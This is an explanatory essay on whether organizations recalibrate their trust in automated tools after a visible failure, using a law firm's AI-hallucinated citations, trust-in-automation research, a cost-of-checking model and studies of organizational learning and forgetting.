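# Whether organizations recalibrate their trust in automated tools after a visible failure

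## What it means to recalibrate trust in a tool

Recalibrating trust in an automated tool means adjusting one's opinion of the tool, and how much one checks its work, to match how often it is wrong. Lawyers use generative AI to find cases and draft briefs, hospitals use programs that score patients for risk, trading firms use algorithms to place orders, and lenders use credit scores to judge borrowers. All of these tools make mistakes, most of which stay within the team that uses the tool. A visible failure is a mistake that becomes known outside that team, through a court, a regulator, a study or a news report. It gives every organization that uses the tool a reason to reconsider how much to trust it.

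People disagree about whether organizations rethink their trust in a tool after it fails, and for how long. One view is that organizations learn a lasting lesson from a public failure. Another is that caution fades because people watch a tool less closely once it has usually been right, which psychologists call automation complacency. Some researchers worry about the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err even though it still outperforms the human alternative. Others hold that new habits last only where software or a rule enforces them. Choosing between these views requires a standard for how much one failure should change trust.

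### Trust, reliance and checking

In everyday speech, "trusting a tool" covers both a belief and a way of behaving. Trust in the narrow sense is a person's or an organization's belief about how reliable the tool is. Reliance is acting on the tool's output, regardless of that belief. Verification practice is how, and how often, people actually check the output before using it.

An organization's rules for using a tool can differ sharply from how its people use it, as happened at Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street law firm. The firm apologized to a bankruptcy judge in New York in a letter that Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) dates to April 18, 2026. Its emergency motion had contained hallucinated citations, meaning cases or quotations that a generative AI tool had invented and presented as real. The firm's lawyers had to complete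 two training modules before using generative AI tools, and according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, those modules included the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* reported that the office manual also required lawyers to check every AI-generated answer and citation independently before it went to a court or a client. They did not follow that requirement on this motion. A separate citation review, which should catch errors from any source, also missed them. Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm on the other side of the case, pointed them out.

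The firm said it had almost no trust in AI, yet it relied on AI completely in this case, and its checks failed twice. Nobody outside the firm knows what the individual lawyers believed. They may have trusted the tool, assumed a colleague would check the output later, or run short of time.

A standard account of how such gaps arise is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how pilots, plant operators, drivers and others use automated systems. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. Beliefs about the tool shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on the tool or not, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure, the effort of switching the system on and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack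 the time to engage it. By the same logic, a lawyer may distrust a chatbot but lack the time to look up the cases it cites. Lee and See's "attitude" has an emotional side that is hard to ascribe to a bank or a hospital, so for organizations, trust here means a belief about the tool's reliability.

Lee and See define calibrated trust as trust that matches what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds the tool's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also argue that trust should be specific to a particular function and moment, because a tool may be good at one thing and poor at another. If an AI system summarizes contracts well but invents case law, a lawyer should trust its summaries more than its citations. People have made such distinctions in laboratory experiments that Lee and See review, where a fault in one automatic controller did not lower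 operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

The matching terms for behavior come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, which they often attribute to false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who must work with it. According to Lee and See, overtrust leads to misuse and distrust leads to disuse. After a failure, an organization can therefore err by continuing to rely on a tool that does not deserve it or by abandoning one that was better than any alternative it had.

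### What can follow a visible failure

Five outcomes are possible, and an organization may pass through more than one of them:

- No change. Staff use the tool and check its output as they did before.
- A brief dip. Reliance falls or checking rises for some weeks or months, and then both drift back.
- Lasting change. The extra checking becomes normal, either as a habit or because something enforces it.
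- Abandonment. The organization stops using the tool and goes back to people, or to some other method.
- Replacement by a new version. The vendor or the organization swaps the tool for a successor, so that the thing that failed is no longer in use.

None of these responses is right or wrong in itself. "No change" is correct for a firm that was already checking everything. Abandonment makes sense if people do the job better than the tool, but whether they abandon it depends a lot on how good they think they are. Lee and See cite a study of an in-car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust in the aid, and use of it, more among people driving in a familiar city than among people driving in an unfamiliar one. The drivers who knew the city were more confident in finding their own way. By analogy, the same failure might lead a firm with experienced staff to drop a tool and a firm without them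 to keep it.

Laboratory studies give the most support to a brief dip in trust. Lee and See distinguish acute failures, where a tool breaks and then returns to its previous performance, from chronic ones, where the fault is permanent, as with a software bug. After an acute failure, trust falls and then recovers. After a chronic one, it keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. The largest effect is immediate, and the rest decays exponentially. An equation of this kind explained between 60% and 86% of the variance in how much operators relied on the automation. However, these studies tested individuals using simplified simulations, where they quickly saw the results of their choices. An organization may take months to discover that a document was wrong, or may never discover it.

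### How much one failure should change

Checking costs time, so nobody should check everything regardless of the stakes. A simple rule gives the break-even point. Let p be the tool's error rate, L the loss from an error that goes undetected, d the chance that a check catches the error, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

p × L × d > c

or, put another way, when the error rate is higher than c / (L × d).

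Suppose a firm uses an AI tool to produce citations. A check costs $15 in staff time and catches 95% of errors, and each error that slips through costs $5,000. Checking then saves money only if the tool's error rate is above 15 / (5,000 × 0.95), or 0.316%, which is about one error in every 317 uses.

The firm has to estimate the tool's true error rate from experience. The usual way to do this is with a Beta distribution, which expresses a belief about a rate as if it came from a record of past trials. A Beta(1, 99) prior gives the starting belief the weight of 100 imaginary uses, one of which went wrong. After n real uses with k errors, the estimated error rate is (1 + k) / (100 + n).

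| Stage | Estimated error rate | Expected saving from one check | Worth $15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first use | 1/100 = 1.00% | $47.50 | Yes |
| After 500 clean uses | 1/600 = 0.17% | $7.92 | No |
| After one failure | 2/601 = 0.33% | $15.81 | Yes |
| After 33 more clean uses | 2/634 = 0.315% | $14.98 | No |

A single failure doubles the estimate from 0.17% to 0.33%, just enough to make checking worthwhile. After 33 uses without a failure, the estimate falls back below the threshold for checking. If the firm uses the tool ten times a day, checking is justified for less than a week.

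The firm in this example checks more after the failure and then relaxes, although it remembers the failure and has taken it into account. An observer who came back a month later could mistake this for organizational forgetting, the loss over time of practices that an organization had once adopted. A return to less checking does not by itself prove that anyone forgot. Lee and See report a similar argument by the psychologist Neville Moray, who held that operators who watch a reliable machine only occasionally may be doing the best they can by balancing the effort of watching against the probability of a fault.

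That defense does not hold for every task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out how people in a flight simulation should best divide their attention among several jobs, one of them automated. The best pattern of monitoring was the same however reliable the automation was, but participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable followed a worse pattern than others did. So whether reduced monitoring is sensible or careless depends on the consequences of checking less in the particular task, and someone has to work those out.

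The result in this example also depends on the loss per error. With the other figures unchanged, one failure after 500 clean uses changes the decision only if that loss is between about $4,700 and $9,500. At $1,000, the check is never worth its $15 cost, even at the start. At $50,000, it saves about $79 on average even after 500 clean uses, so the firm should have been checking all along and the failure should not change its decision. If it starts checking only after the failure, it is correcting an old mistake. For a large law firm whose name ends up in the national press, the loss from a hallucinated citation is surely well above $9,500, so it would be hard to excuse such a firm for relaxing its checks after 33 good citations.

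An organization may also learn about the consequences of errors from a visible failure. It may find that opposing lawyers look up citations, or that judges impose penalties, and so raise its estimate of the loss, L. If the failure in the example raised the firm's estimate from $5,000 to $20,000, checking would remain worth its cost for about 1,900 further clean uses instead of 33. Lasting change can therefore also be rational, and is more likely to be when the surprise was about the consequences.

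Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a fuller version of the rule. They model a worker who can do a task by hand, pass it to an AI system, or pass it on and then verify the result. The worker's net gain from verifying with effort s is

(1 − p_a) × φ(s) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] − C_v(s)

Here p_a is the AI's chance of success, so 1 − p_a is its error rate. The function φ(s) is the chance that the effort detects an error, and C_v(s) is the cost of that effort. The bracket replaces the simple loss L. It is the sum of the worker's benefit from success, b, and loss from failure, ℓ, multiplied by the chance p_w that the worker succeeds when redoing the task, minus the cost C_w of redoing it. Catching an error is worth less when redoing the task is costly or likely to fail.

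In this model, effort can take any level and has diminishing returns, which is more realistic than a check that is either on or off. Huang and colleagues prove that even so, arbitrarily small differences in people's ability to verify can make them switch from one way of working to another, for instance from verified delegation to delegation with no checks. Two nearly identical firms could thus react in opposite ways to the same failure without either being irrational.

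A firm that followed the rule from the beginning would stop checking after 217 of the 500 clean uses, because at that point the estimate drops below 0.316%. For the remaining 283, "clean" can only mean that nobody complained. If errors reliably come to light some other way, through an opponent or a judge, the count is still valid. If they do not, the estimate keeps falling without justification, because the firm no longer sees the errors. Lee and See describe the same loop in human operators, who monitor a highly trusted system less often, so their trust may keep growing even while occasional faults occur. Abandoning a tool can likewise keep trust low, because operators who have gone back to manual control cannot see the automatic controller improve. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust does not fully recover when reliability does.

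The remedy is to keep checking a few outputs at random. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) builds this into an algorithm that decides which AI answers to check. The algorithm accepts some answers, rejects others and refers the doubtful ones to a trusted but costly source. It also sends that source a random sample of the accepted and rejected answers, because it can adjust its thresholds only on answers that have been checked. For the firm in the example, checking one use in 20 at random would cost 75 cents per use on average and would keep supplying evidence for its estimate.

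### Where the calculation breaks down

The Beta calculation treats each use of a tool as independent, but many faults cause a series of related errors. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. One fault affected all the position readings that day, so counting each as a separate test of the system would have been badly misleading. If an AI tool tends to invent cases when there is little real law on a question, its errors will also cluster, and the risk on the next question of the same kind is far above 0.33%. The sensible response to this type of failure is to check related work at once. According to Law360, Sullivan & Cromwell did this by reviewing all its other filings in the case again, and it found no further errors that it attributed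 to AI.

Tools also change, and both the 500 clean uses and the failure are evidence about the version that produced them. When a vendor ships a new model, the old record may provide little evidence about it, and a cautious firm would return to its starting estimate of 1% and check the next 217 uses. At 50 uses a month, that takes more than four months, by which time the vendor may have released another version. A firm that uses the tool only occasionally might never check enough uses of one version to justify stopping. However, people do not reset their trust this completely. Lee and See found that early experience has a lasting effect, so people trust and use a system less if it starts out unreliable, even after it has improved.

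A harder problem for the rule is that the person who decides whether to check may not bear the full loss from an error. If only $2,000 of the $5,000 loss falls on the junior lawyer who does the checking, then even after the failure a check saves that lawyer an expected $6.32 but takes $15 worth of effort. The lawyer skips it, even though it would have been worthwhile for the firm. Huang and colleagues model this by giving the worker and the institution separate benefits and losses. In their illustrative figures, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, and some workers who act rationally become less useful to the institution once they have AI.

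The loss can also fall entirely on people outside the organization. Sullivan & Cromwell's clients were liquidators trying to trace money for the victims of an alleged scam operation, and Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) complained that they had lost a couple of weeks because of the errors. An organization that doesn't bear the loss can have calibrated trust in its tool and still check far too little.

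### What counts as evidence

The question is how often organizations check a tool's output before a failure, soon after it, and much later. There is very little direct evidence on this.

Audits come closest to measuring how often people check a tool's work. An auditor who samples finished work, or reads the logs of who opened which source, can count checks instead of relying on what people report. Such studies are rare and usually cover one site over one period, and people who know an auditor is coming may take more care than usual. Enforcement records offer some of the same detail, since regulators can demand documents that researchers would never see. But regulators mostly investigate firms they already suspect, so their files are a poor guide to ordinary firms.

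Repeat failures are the next best evidence. If an organization fails in the same way twice, whatever it did after the first failure did not prevent the second. But a repeat doesn't show how often people checked the tool's output in between. At the example's error rate of 0.33%, a firm that checked every output but missed one error in 20 would still let through one or two errors in 10,000 uses, so a very large user might fail publicly twice despite an excellent record. The absence of a repeat is also weak evidence, because an error counts only if somebody notices it.

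Surveys reach many more organizations but rely on what people report about themselves, and the results depend heavily on whether the question is about belief or practice. Sonar, a company that sells tools for verifying code, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 State of Code report. It found that 96% do not fully trust AI-generated code, while only 48% always verify it before committing it (adding it to the project's shared record). Part of this gap comes from the wording, since even slight doubt counts as not fully trusting and a single skipped check rules out "always". Under the expected-cost rule, a developer with a trivial change may be right to skip the check. Effort also matters, since 38% said that AI code takes more work to review than a colleague's. Sonar has a commercial interest in reporting a gap between trust and verification.

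A much larger survey of the general public shows a similar pattern. Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) led with the finding that more than half are unwilling to trust AI. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI. Stated distrust is evidently a poor predictor of whether people check AI output. Neither survey followed the same people from before a failure to after it, as a test of recalibration would need to do.

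Written policies are easy to collect and date, but they show only that an organization made a decision, not that anyone acted on it. Few firms could show stricter AI rules than Sullivan & Cromwell had in force when it filed its motion, yet Above the Law counted roughly 40 corrections in the schedule attached to the firm's letter, some of them for ordinary human errors.

Raw counts of incidents are the least informative evidence. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, notes that a database of court filings with AI errors grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. This fifteenfold rise doesn't show whether lawyers learned from the earlier cases, because the number of filings prepared with AI is missing. If that number also rose fifteenfold, the error rate stayed the same, and if it rose thirtyfold, the rate halved. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned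 to look for invented cases, so a larger share of the errors now comes to light, which alone would raise the count.

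## The view that failures teach lasting lessons

The best case that organizations learn from failure and keep what they learn comes from studies of airlines, railroads and rocket launch providers. They record how often they operate, so researchers can calculate whether the failure rate falls after an accident. Researchers can't do the same for court filings that lawyers prepare with AI, because nobody knows how many there are.

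### From a bad result to a new routine

The theory behind this view comes from Richard Cyert and James March. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) describes how companies make decisions when they cannot examine every option. A company runs mostly on routines and judges its results against an aspiration level, the result it expects to reach based on its own past results and those of similar companies. Managers leave the routines alone until results fall below that level, then search for a cause and a remedy, usually starting close to the problem and to what they already do. If the remedy works, the search ends and the remedy becomes part of the routine.

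A lesson can outlast the memory of a failure when it becomes part of routine work. Suppose a law firm never expects a judge to question its citations, and then one does. The partners decide that a second lawyer will open every cited case before the firm files a brief. New lawyers learn this as the firm's normal procedure, even if they never hear about the embarrassment. Dropping the step would take a decision, and nobody has much reason to propose one while filings go through without trouble.

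In this theory, people search because of bad results, which are not the same as errors. In 2002, for example, a piece of insulation broke off NASA's space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and there was little follow-up, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). The same kind of fault destroyed the shuttle Columbia in 2003 and killed its crew of seven. This time investigators reviewed 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

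### Accident rates after accidents

In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Haunschild and Sullivan studied 310 US commercial airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and lesser safety incidents between 1983 and 1997. The average rate was 4.07 events per 100,000 departures. They predicted each airline's rate in a given year from its events in the previous three years, counting the latest year in full, the middle year at two-thirds and the earliest at one-third. This weighting fitted the data better than counting all past events equally, which suggests that older accidents matter less.

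Airlines learned a little from past events. Each additional past event was associated with 0.041 fewer events per 100,000 departures. An airline with about five more past events than average (one standard deviation) would have a rate 0.2 lower, or 5% of the average rate.

The variety of causes mattered far more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error, and measured their diversity as

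−Σ Pᵢ × ln(Pᵢ)

where Pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. The index is zero if every cause belongs to one category and rises as the causes spread out. An increase of one standard deviation in the diversity of an airline's recent causes went with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, about 41% of the average rate. With diversity in the model, the number of past events no longer had a statistically clear effect.

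An airline executive gave an example of why variety among failures might help. In one accident, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In another within the same year, a maintenance crew forgot to put back the engines' drive covers, and both engines lost oil in flight. Either accident alone would have looked like one person's mistake, but together they led the airline to a common cause, its pressure on everyone to depart on time.

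They found that past errors of a particular type reduced later errors of the same type only among events with a single cause. Accidents that combined two or three causes did not make the same combination less likely, which fits poorly with the view that failures teach lasting lessons. Hallucinated citations usually reach a judge through a combination of causes, as they did at Sullivan & Cromwell. If law firms resemble airlines, they would be slow to stop repeating this kind of failure.

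*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010), a study of organizations that launch rockets into orbit, provides stronger evidence that lessons last. According to strategy+business, Madsen and Desai analyzed more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. They used logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and found that organizations with past failures were less likely to fail later than organizations without any. In their model, which also included a rate at which knowledge fades, organizations kept 89% of what they learned from failures after one year, compared with 34% of what they learned from successes. If those rates stay constant, half the knowledge from a failure is lost in about six years, and half the knowledge from a success in less than eight months.

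Madsen and Desai also found that the size of a failure affected how well organizations learned from it. According to the University of Colorado Denver release, spectacular failures were often followed by better long-run performance, while organizations learned little from small failures and near misses. Haunschild and Sullivan, however, found that airlines with more severe past events went on to have more events overall, although the reverse was true for specialist airlines, which have few types of aircraft.

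### Learning from one's own failures and from other people's

The launch result above concerns an organization's own failures. Vicarious learning means changing practice because of another organization's failure. It matters a great deal for automated tools because most firms that use a tool will never have a widely reported failure themselves.

The railroad studies give vicarious learning the most support. In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Baum and Dahlin (2007) tracked the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001 and compared each railroad's accident rate with its aspiration level. When the rate differed from that level, the railroad learned less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. Drawing on Cyert and March, Baum and Dahlin argue that managers search locally when results are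 near what they expected and more widely when they are not.

Dahlin and Baum (2025) returned to the same industry and years in *My Accident or Yours?* to study how railroads learn from each other's accidents. A railroad can analyze its own accident, copy another railroad's response, adopt the recommendations of an agency that investigated a particular accident, or obey a new regulation based on the pattern of accidents across the industry. Dahlin and Baum found that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own, and that they did so through recommendations and regulations. They concluded that failures are "too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own". Some of the apparently voluntary learning in the earlier studies may therefore have been compliance.

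Haunschild and Sullivan found that specialist airlines benefited from variety in the causes of their own accidents. Generalists, which fly many types of aircraft, did not, but their accident rates fell as the industry accumulated miles. This is weak evidence that they learned from other airlines' experience, because aircraft quality and the number of safety rules also rise every year, along with industry miles.

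### Opportunity, motivation and ability

Some organizations learn from a failure and others do not. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) reviews research on individuals, teams and organizations and groups the conditions for learning under the three headings in its title.

Opportunity means having information about what went wrong and enough time to study it. A heavy workload leaves less time. A study of banks suggests that a failure can also destroy the information. Banks learned more from other banks that nearly failed than from those that did fail, because the survivors could still explain how they had recovered.

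Motivation is the willingness to use that information, and blame is one of the main things that weaken it. Dahlin and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's report on industrial accidents, 70% to 80% of which had been blamed on operators until a re-examination reduced the share to between 30% and 40%. An organization that has fired the operator tends to think it has fixed the problem. By the same logic, a law firm that fires the associate who pasted in an invented case may leave its review process unchanged.

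Ability covers the skill to find the cause of a failure and change the practice. Sixteen clinics that adopted a new method of heart surgery improved at different speeds, even after the same number of operations. Training and review can build this skill. After each mission, Israeli fighter crews describe what they thought was happening while they watch footage from their aircraft's cameras, and they discover how inaccurate their impressions were. Software users could check their impressions in a similar way against a log, such as one of the sources a lawyer opened or the alerts a doctor dismissed.

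More failures do not always lead to more learning. Neuroscience News' *Do We Really Learn From Failure?* summarizes a study of bypass operations by 307 California heart surgeons at 133 hospitals from 2003 to 2018. The study counted a patient's death as a failure and found that surgeons reached a point where they stopped learning from their own failures. Surgeons with a higher perceived ability to learn reached it later. It is unclear whether whole organizations stop learning from their failures in the same way.

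### Other explanations for falling accident rates

US airlines' accident rate fell steeply between the 1950s and the 1990s, but better aircraft could explain much of that drop even if no airline learned from a crash. Haunschild and Sullivan therefore compared airlines that flew in the same years, giving each year its own term in the model to absorb any improvement that reached all airlines at once. Their main results did not change. A study of AI tools would need the same precaution, because if a vendor releases a model that invents fewer cases, failures per use will fall even at firms that don't check its output.

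Regression to the mean is harder to dismiss. Accidents depend partly on luck, so an airline that has had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whatever it does. Haunschild and Sullivan point out that luck should have reduced repeats of every type of error, but they found a reduction only for single-cause events. This is a fair defense of that finding, but it does not cover the rest of the study.

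A related statistical problem could undermine the whole literature. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, examined the common method of predicting the next failure from running totals of past successes and past failures. If failures occur at random and the record is cut after each one, every complete stretch is a run of successes that ends in a failure. The failure therefore always comes when the stretch's count of successes is highest, and the regression shows risk rising with past successes. Because the real risk is constant, the regression offsets this rise by showing risk falling with past failures, which looks exactly like learning. In one simulated record of 1,000 events with a constant 1% risk, each past failure appeared to cut the risk by 3.1 percentage points, more than the entire risk.

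They then studied liver transplants in the United States. The common method showed strong learning, but it showed an effect about twice as large in random data. They also ran a better test on more than 111,000 transplants. When a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same center was, if anything, more likely to die, with a risk 0.74 percentage points above the baseline of about 1%. Earlier deaths, up to ten transplants back, generally made no difference.

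Bennett and Snyder list the airline, railroad and launch studies among those with similar methods, but say that their criticism does not necessarily refute them. The launch study seems the most vulnerable to the criticism because it uses running totals of both successes and failures. The airline study is less vulnerable because it used a three-year window, which is close to the remedy that Bennett and Snyder recommend, and because its main finding concerns the variety of causes. In Bennett and Snyder's own transplant test, transplants at a center were on average nine days apart, so ten of them cover about three months. The test would therefore have shown no learning at a hospital that took a year to change its procedures.

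The industry's average safety could also improve without any airline learning, if accident-prone airlines went bankrupt. Many airlines did fail or merge in these years. Haunschild and Sullivan's main results held in models that compare each airline only with its own record, which rules out the simple explanation that safer airlines last longer. The remaining record would still look too good if an airline closed just as its safety was getting worse.

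Perhaps the biggest doubt is whether lessons from crashes apply to software. Crashes are obvious, but a wrong output often does no visible harm. Dahlin and colleagues call a good outcome from a faulty process a "spurious success", and a bad outcome from a correct process a "spurious failure". In hospitals, for example, some patients survive mistakes, and very sick patients may die after excellent care. Both kinds of outcome make it harder to learn what works. They suggest that this difficulty helps explain why the risk of dying in a car accident halved over 25 years and train accidents fell by 70%, while the measured risk of dying from a hospital error rose by 350%. Part of that rise comes from new definitions and better measurement, but they see little sign of improvement.

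Errors are easier to identify in some automated tools than in others. An opposing lawyer can find out in minutes whether a case cited by a tool exists. But when a risk score fails to flag a patient who then deteriorates, the hospital may not be able to tell whether the score is flawed or missed the patient by chance.

### What this view predicts for automated tools

If failures teach lasting lessons, an organization's repeat failures per use should fall after a visible failure and stay down, even as staff leave and years pass without another visible failure. A lesson can fade slowly and still count as lasting. Suppose a firm has ten failures per 10,000 uses, and one public failure cuts this to five. If the benefit then shrinks by 11% a year, as in the launch study, the rate will have risen to only about 7.2 after five years. A return to ten within a year or two, with the same tool and the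 same stakes, would count against the view and in favor of a cycle of learning and forgetting.

Vicarious learning predicts that failure rates should also fall at firms that have not failed, once a competitor's failure becomes known. Both effects should be largest where errors are easy to recognize and have serious consequences, and where someone outside the organization investigates them. A fall counts as learning only if it comes from better checking or more careful use, which cannot be determined from failure rates alone when the tool itself is improving.

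## The view that caution fades when nothing goes wrong

An organization can learn from a failure and still repeat it years later. After the failure, its people check more carefully, and the checks help prevent another one. But a long stretch without trouble makes the checks look unnecessary, so people begin to skip them and the risk rises again. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) developed this idea in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, a study of why organizations that have changed for the better change back.

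### Two shuttle accidents and 146 drug companies

Haunschild and colleagues built the theory from the histories of NASA's space shuttles Challenger, which exploded soon after liftoff in January 1986, and Columbia, lost 17 years later. Francisco Polidoro describes the years between in a UT Austin News column, *On Challenger Anniversary, We Need to do Better Remembering Lessons* (2016). NASA responded to Challenger by hiring more safety staff, raising their status and strengthening its safety procedures. Then managers focused more on deadlines and costs, and again came to see potential problems as acceptable. Haunschild and colleagues concluded that a serious error moves an organization toward safety and away from other goals, such as efficiency or innovation. As this effect weakens, the organization returns to those other goals, and pursuing them leads to the next error.

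Two accidents at one agency can suggest a theory but are too few to test it, so Haunschild and colleagues studied every pharmaceutical company that introduced a drug approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States from 1997 to 2004. Of these 146 companies, 48 had a serious drug error in that period, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). Such an error can force a company to withdraw a drug for safety reasons, lead the FDA to reject a new one, or result in a boxed warning on a drug's label.

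The study inferred companies' focus from their activity, since focus can't be observed directly. It treated clinical trials and scientific articles about their results as signs of a focus on safety, and new patent applications as signs of a focus on innovation. After a serious error, companies ran more and larger trials, published more about them and applied for fewer patents. *Why Organizations Forget What They Learn From Failures* (2016), an article by Polidoro that Fernando Fischmann reposted, adds that the extra attention to safety extended to the company's other products, which looks more like general caution than an effort to fix one drug. The increase in safety activity and the drop in patent applications both shrank with time.

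Caution both rose and declined in data covering only eight years. A decline over that period is compatible with both this view and the lasting-lessons view. At the rate in the study of rocket launches, an organization would after eight years still retain 39% of what it learned from a failure. The two views therefore disagree mainly about how quickly the lessons fade.

Haunschild and colleagues also found that the activities that grew as the focus on safety weakened led to later errors. One possible reason is carelessness. Another is that a company that develops more drugs has more chances to produce a bad one, even if it tests each with the same care.

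### What wears the caution down

Among the causes of fading caution, Haunschild and colleagues stress competing goals most. Polidoro describes the change as a reversal of the burden of proof. Soon after a failure, a company won't launch a product until someone has proved it safe, but later it launches unless someone proves the product unsafe. A law firm using AI could make the same change without altering its written policy. It might start by filing nothing until a lawyer has opened every cited case, and end up filing unless somebody notices a problem.

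The pressure at NASA had a long history. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger decision for years, explains in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024) that the agency won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress it would largely pay for itself. The budget assumed a launch rate that NASA never achieved. Managers would not delay a flight unless data clearly showed a serious threat to safety.

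Outside attention also fades as regulators and reporters move on to other events. Polidoro's example is the oil company BP. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and federal investigators urged the company to focus on safety. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded and killed 11, and courts found that BP had kept cutting costs despite the risks. This is weaker evidence of forgetting than the shuttle accidents, because a refinery and an offshore rig are different operations, and the people running the rig may never have learned the lessons of the refinery explosion.

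Staff turnover removes people who remember a failure. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, regardless of how long they have been there, only about a third of those people remain after five years. This matters most when a check depends on somebody remembering why it exists. Knowledge can also be lost when nobody leaves. Polidoro told The Daily Texan (*Researchers study shuttle explosions to explain why organizations repeat mistakes*, 2016) that reorganizations change channels of communication, so an organization can lose a memory that its individual members still have. For example, a lawyer who knows how an AI tool goes wrong is little help to a team that no longer sends them drafts.

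The last cause is success, which people tend to read as proof of safety. Vaughan traces the Challenger disaster to a decision in 1981, when engineers found unexpected damage to the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. They judged the damage acceptable and thought they had fixed its cause, because the next launch showed none. When damage came back on later flights, they accepted more and more of it. Tests indicated that if the first O-ring failed, a second would hold. Vaughan uses the term "normalization" for this process of reinterpreting a departure from the design's expected performance as acceptable. Before the Columbia disaster, NASA likewise treated foam as a maintenance problem, because pieces had hit the shuttle's protective tiles on earlier flights and done little damage.

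The engineers checked at least as much as before, but they applied a lower standard to the results. Their tests grew more sophisticated over the years, and the last stage of each launch review brought together 150 people. Counting checks would miss this kind of decline. Lawyers who keep finding slightly wrong page numbers in AI output may similarly come to regard them as normal and correct them without asking what else the tool got wrong.

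A clean record is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A tool that invents 1% of its citations has a 37% chance of producing 100 real ones in a row. Even if its errors are independent, it takes 299 consecutive clean results to rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

Vaughan's history complicates the idea that organizations forget the lessons of a failure. The official investigation of Columbia concluded that NASA had never fixed the causes of Challenger. If so, the agency added safety staff and procedures but left schedule and budget pressure in place, so it had learned less that it could later forget. Reminders may help people who have forgotten a failure, but they will do little for people who are rewarded for skipping checks to meet deadlines.

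Pressure doesn't always make organizations less cautious, either. Vaughan compares NASA with US air traffic control, which also had budget cuts and staff shortages but mostly stayed safe. Controllers discover problems while planes are in the air and have to settle them with one another immediately. Since the 1990s they have also had a legal right to take part in designing and introducing new technology. Few users of AI tools get feedback that quickly or have that much say over the tool.

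### A simulation of the cycle

Liu and Triantis (2024), in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, turned the theory into equations. Their simulated company has a stock of attention and a stock of safety knowledge. A serious error raises attention, which then erodes at a rate proportional to its current level. Knowledge follows attention with a delay, up and then down. The chance of another error is

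P = γ × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−p(K − χ)))]

where K is safety knowledge, χ is a safety threshold, p stands for pressure from managers and γ sets the overall scale. The more the company knows, the smaller P becomes.

In one set of runs, an error occurs in month 20. Attention rises sharply and then starts to fade, while knowledge keeps growing for a time before it also declines. With no further errors, both return to zero. In another run, attention responds to the current risk of error, which starts at 3.5%. The company then alternates between learning and forgetting, but the swings get smaller, and it ends with slightly more knowledge than it started with. Liu and Triantis expect real companies to keep cycling because new disruptions keep arriving.

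They conclude that a delayed response to a serious error strongly affects how well a company learns in later cycles. Their runs vary the severity of errors, the safety threshold and the volatility of the environment, but not the length of the delay, so the conclusion rests on the structure of the model. A simplified version of the equations shows why delay could matter. Suppose attention to safety, A, starts at 100% after a failure and decays with a time constant of 12 months, so half is gone after about eight months. Let knowledge, K, start at zero and grow by (A − K) / T per month, where T is the delay. If T is three months, knowledge peaks at 63%. If T is 24 months, it peaks at only 25%, because most of the attention fades before the company turns it into knowledge. A firm that waits a year to write a new checking procedure may find that its staff no longer see the need for one.

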